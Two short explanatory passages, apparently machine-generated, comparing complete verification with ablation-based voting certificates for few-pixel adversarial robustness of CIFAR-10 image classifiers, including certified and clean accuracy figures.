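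A verifier also cannot prove more robustness than the network has, and attacks that change ten pixels make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify almost every image. Ablation certified 45.0% at the same budget because it uses a different classifier, whose input rarely includes the changed pixels. The higher figure therefore does not mean that ablation is better at verifying a given network, and the change of classifier lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 78.3%.

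A complete verifier that finishes without a proof has found an adversarial example, but a classifier whose vote is too close to certify may still be robust. This is because the voting certificate assumes that every incomplete image containing a changed pixel could produce a vote for the wrong label.
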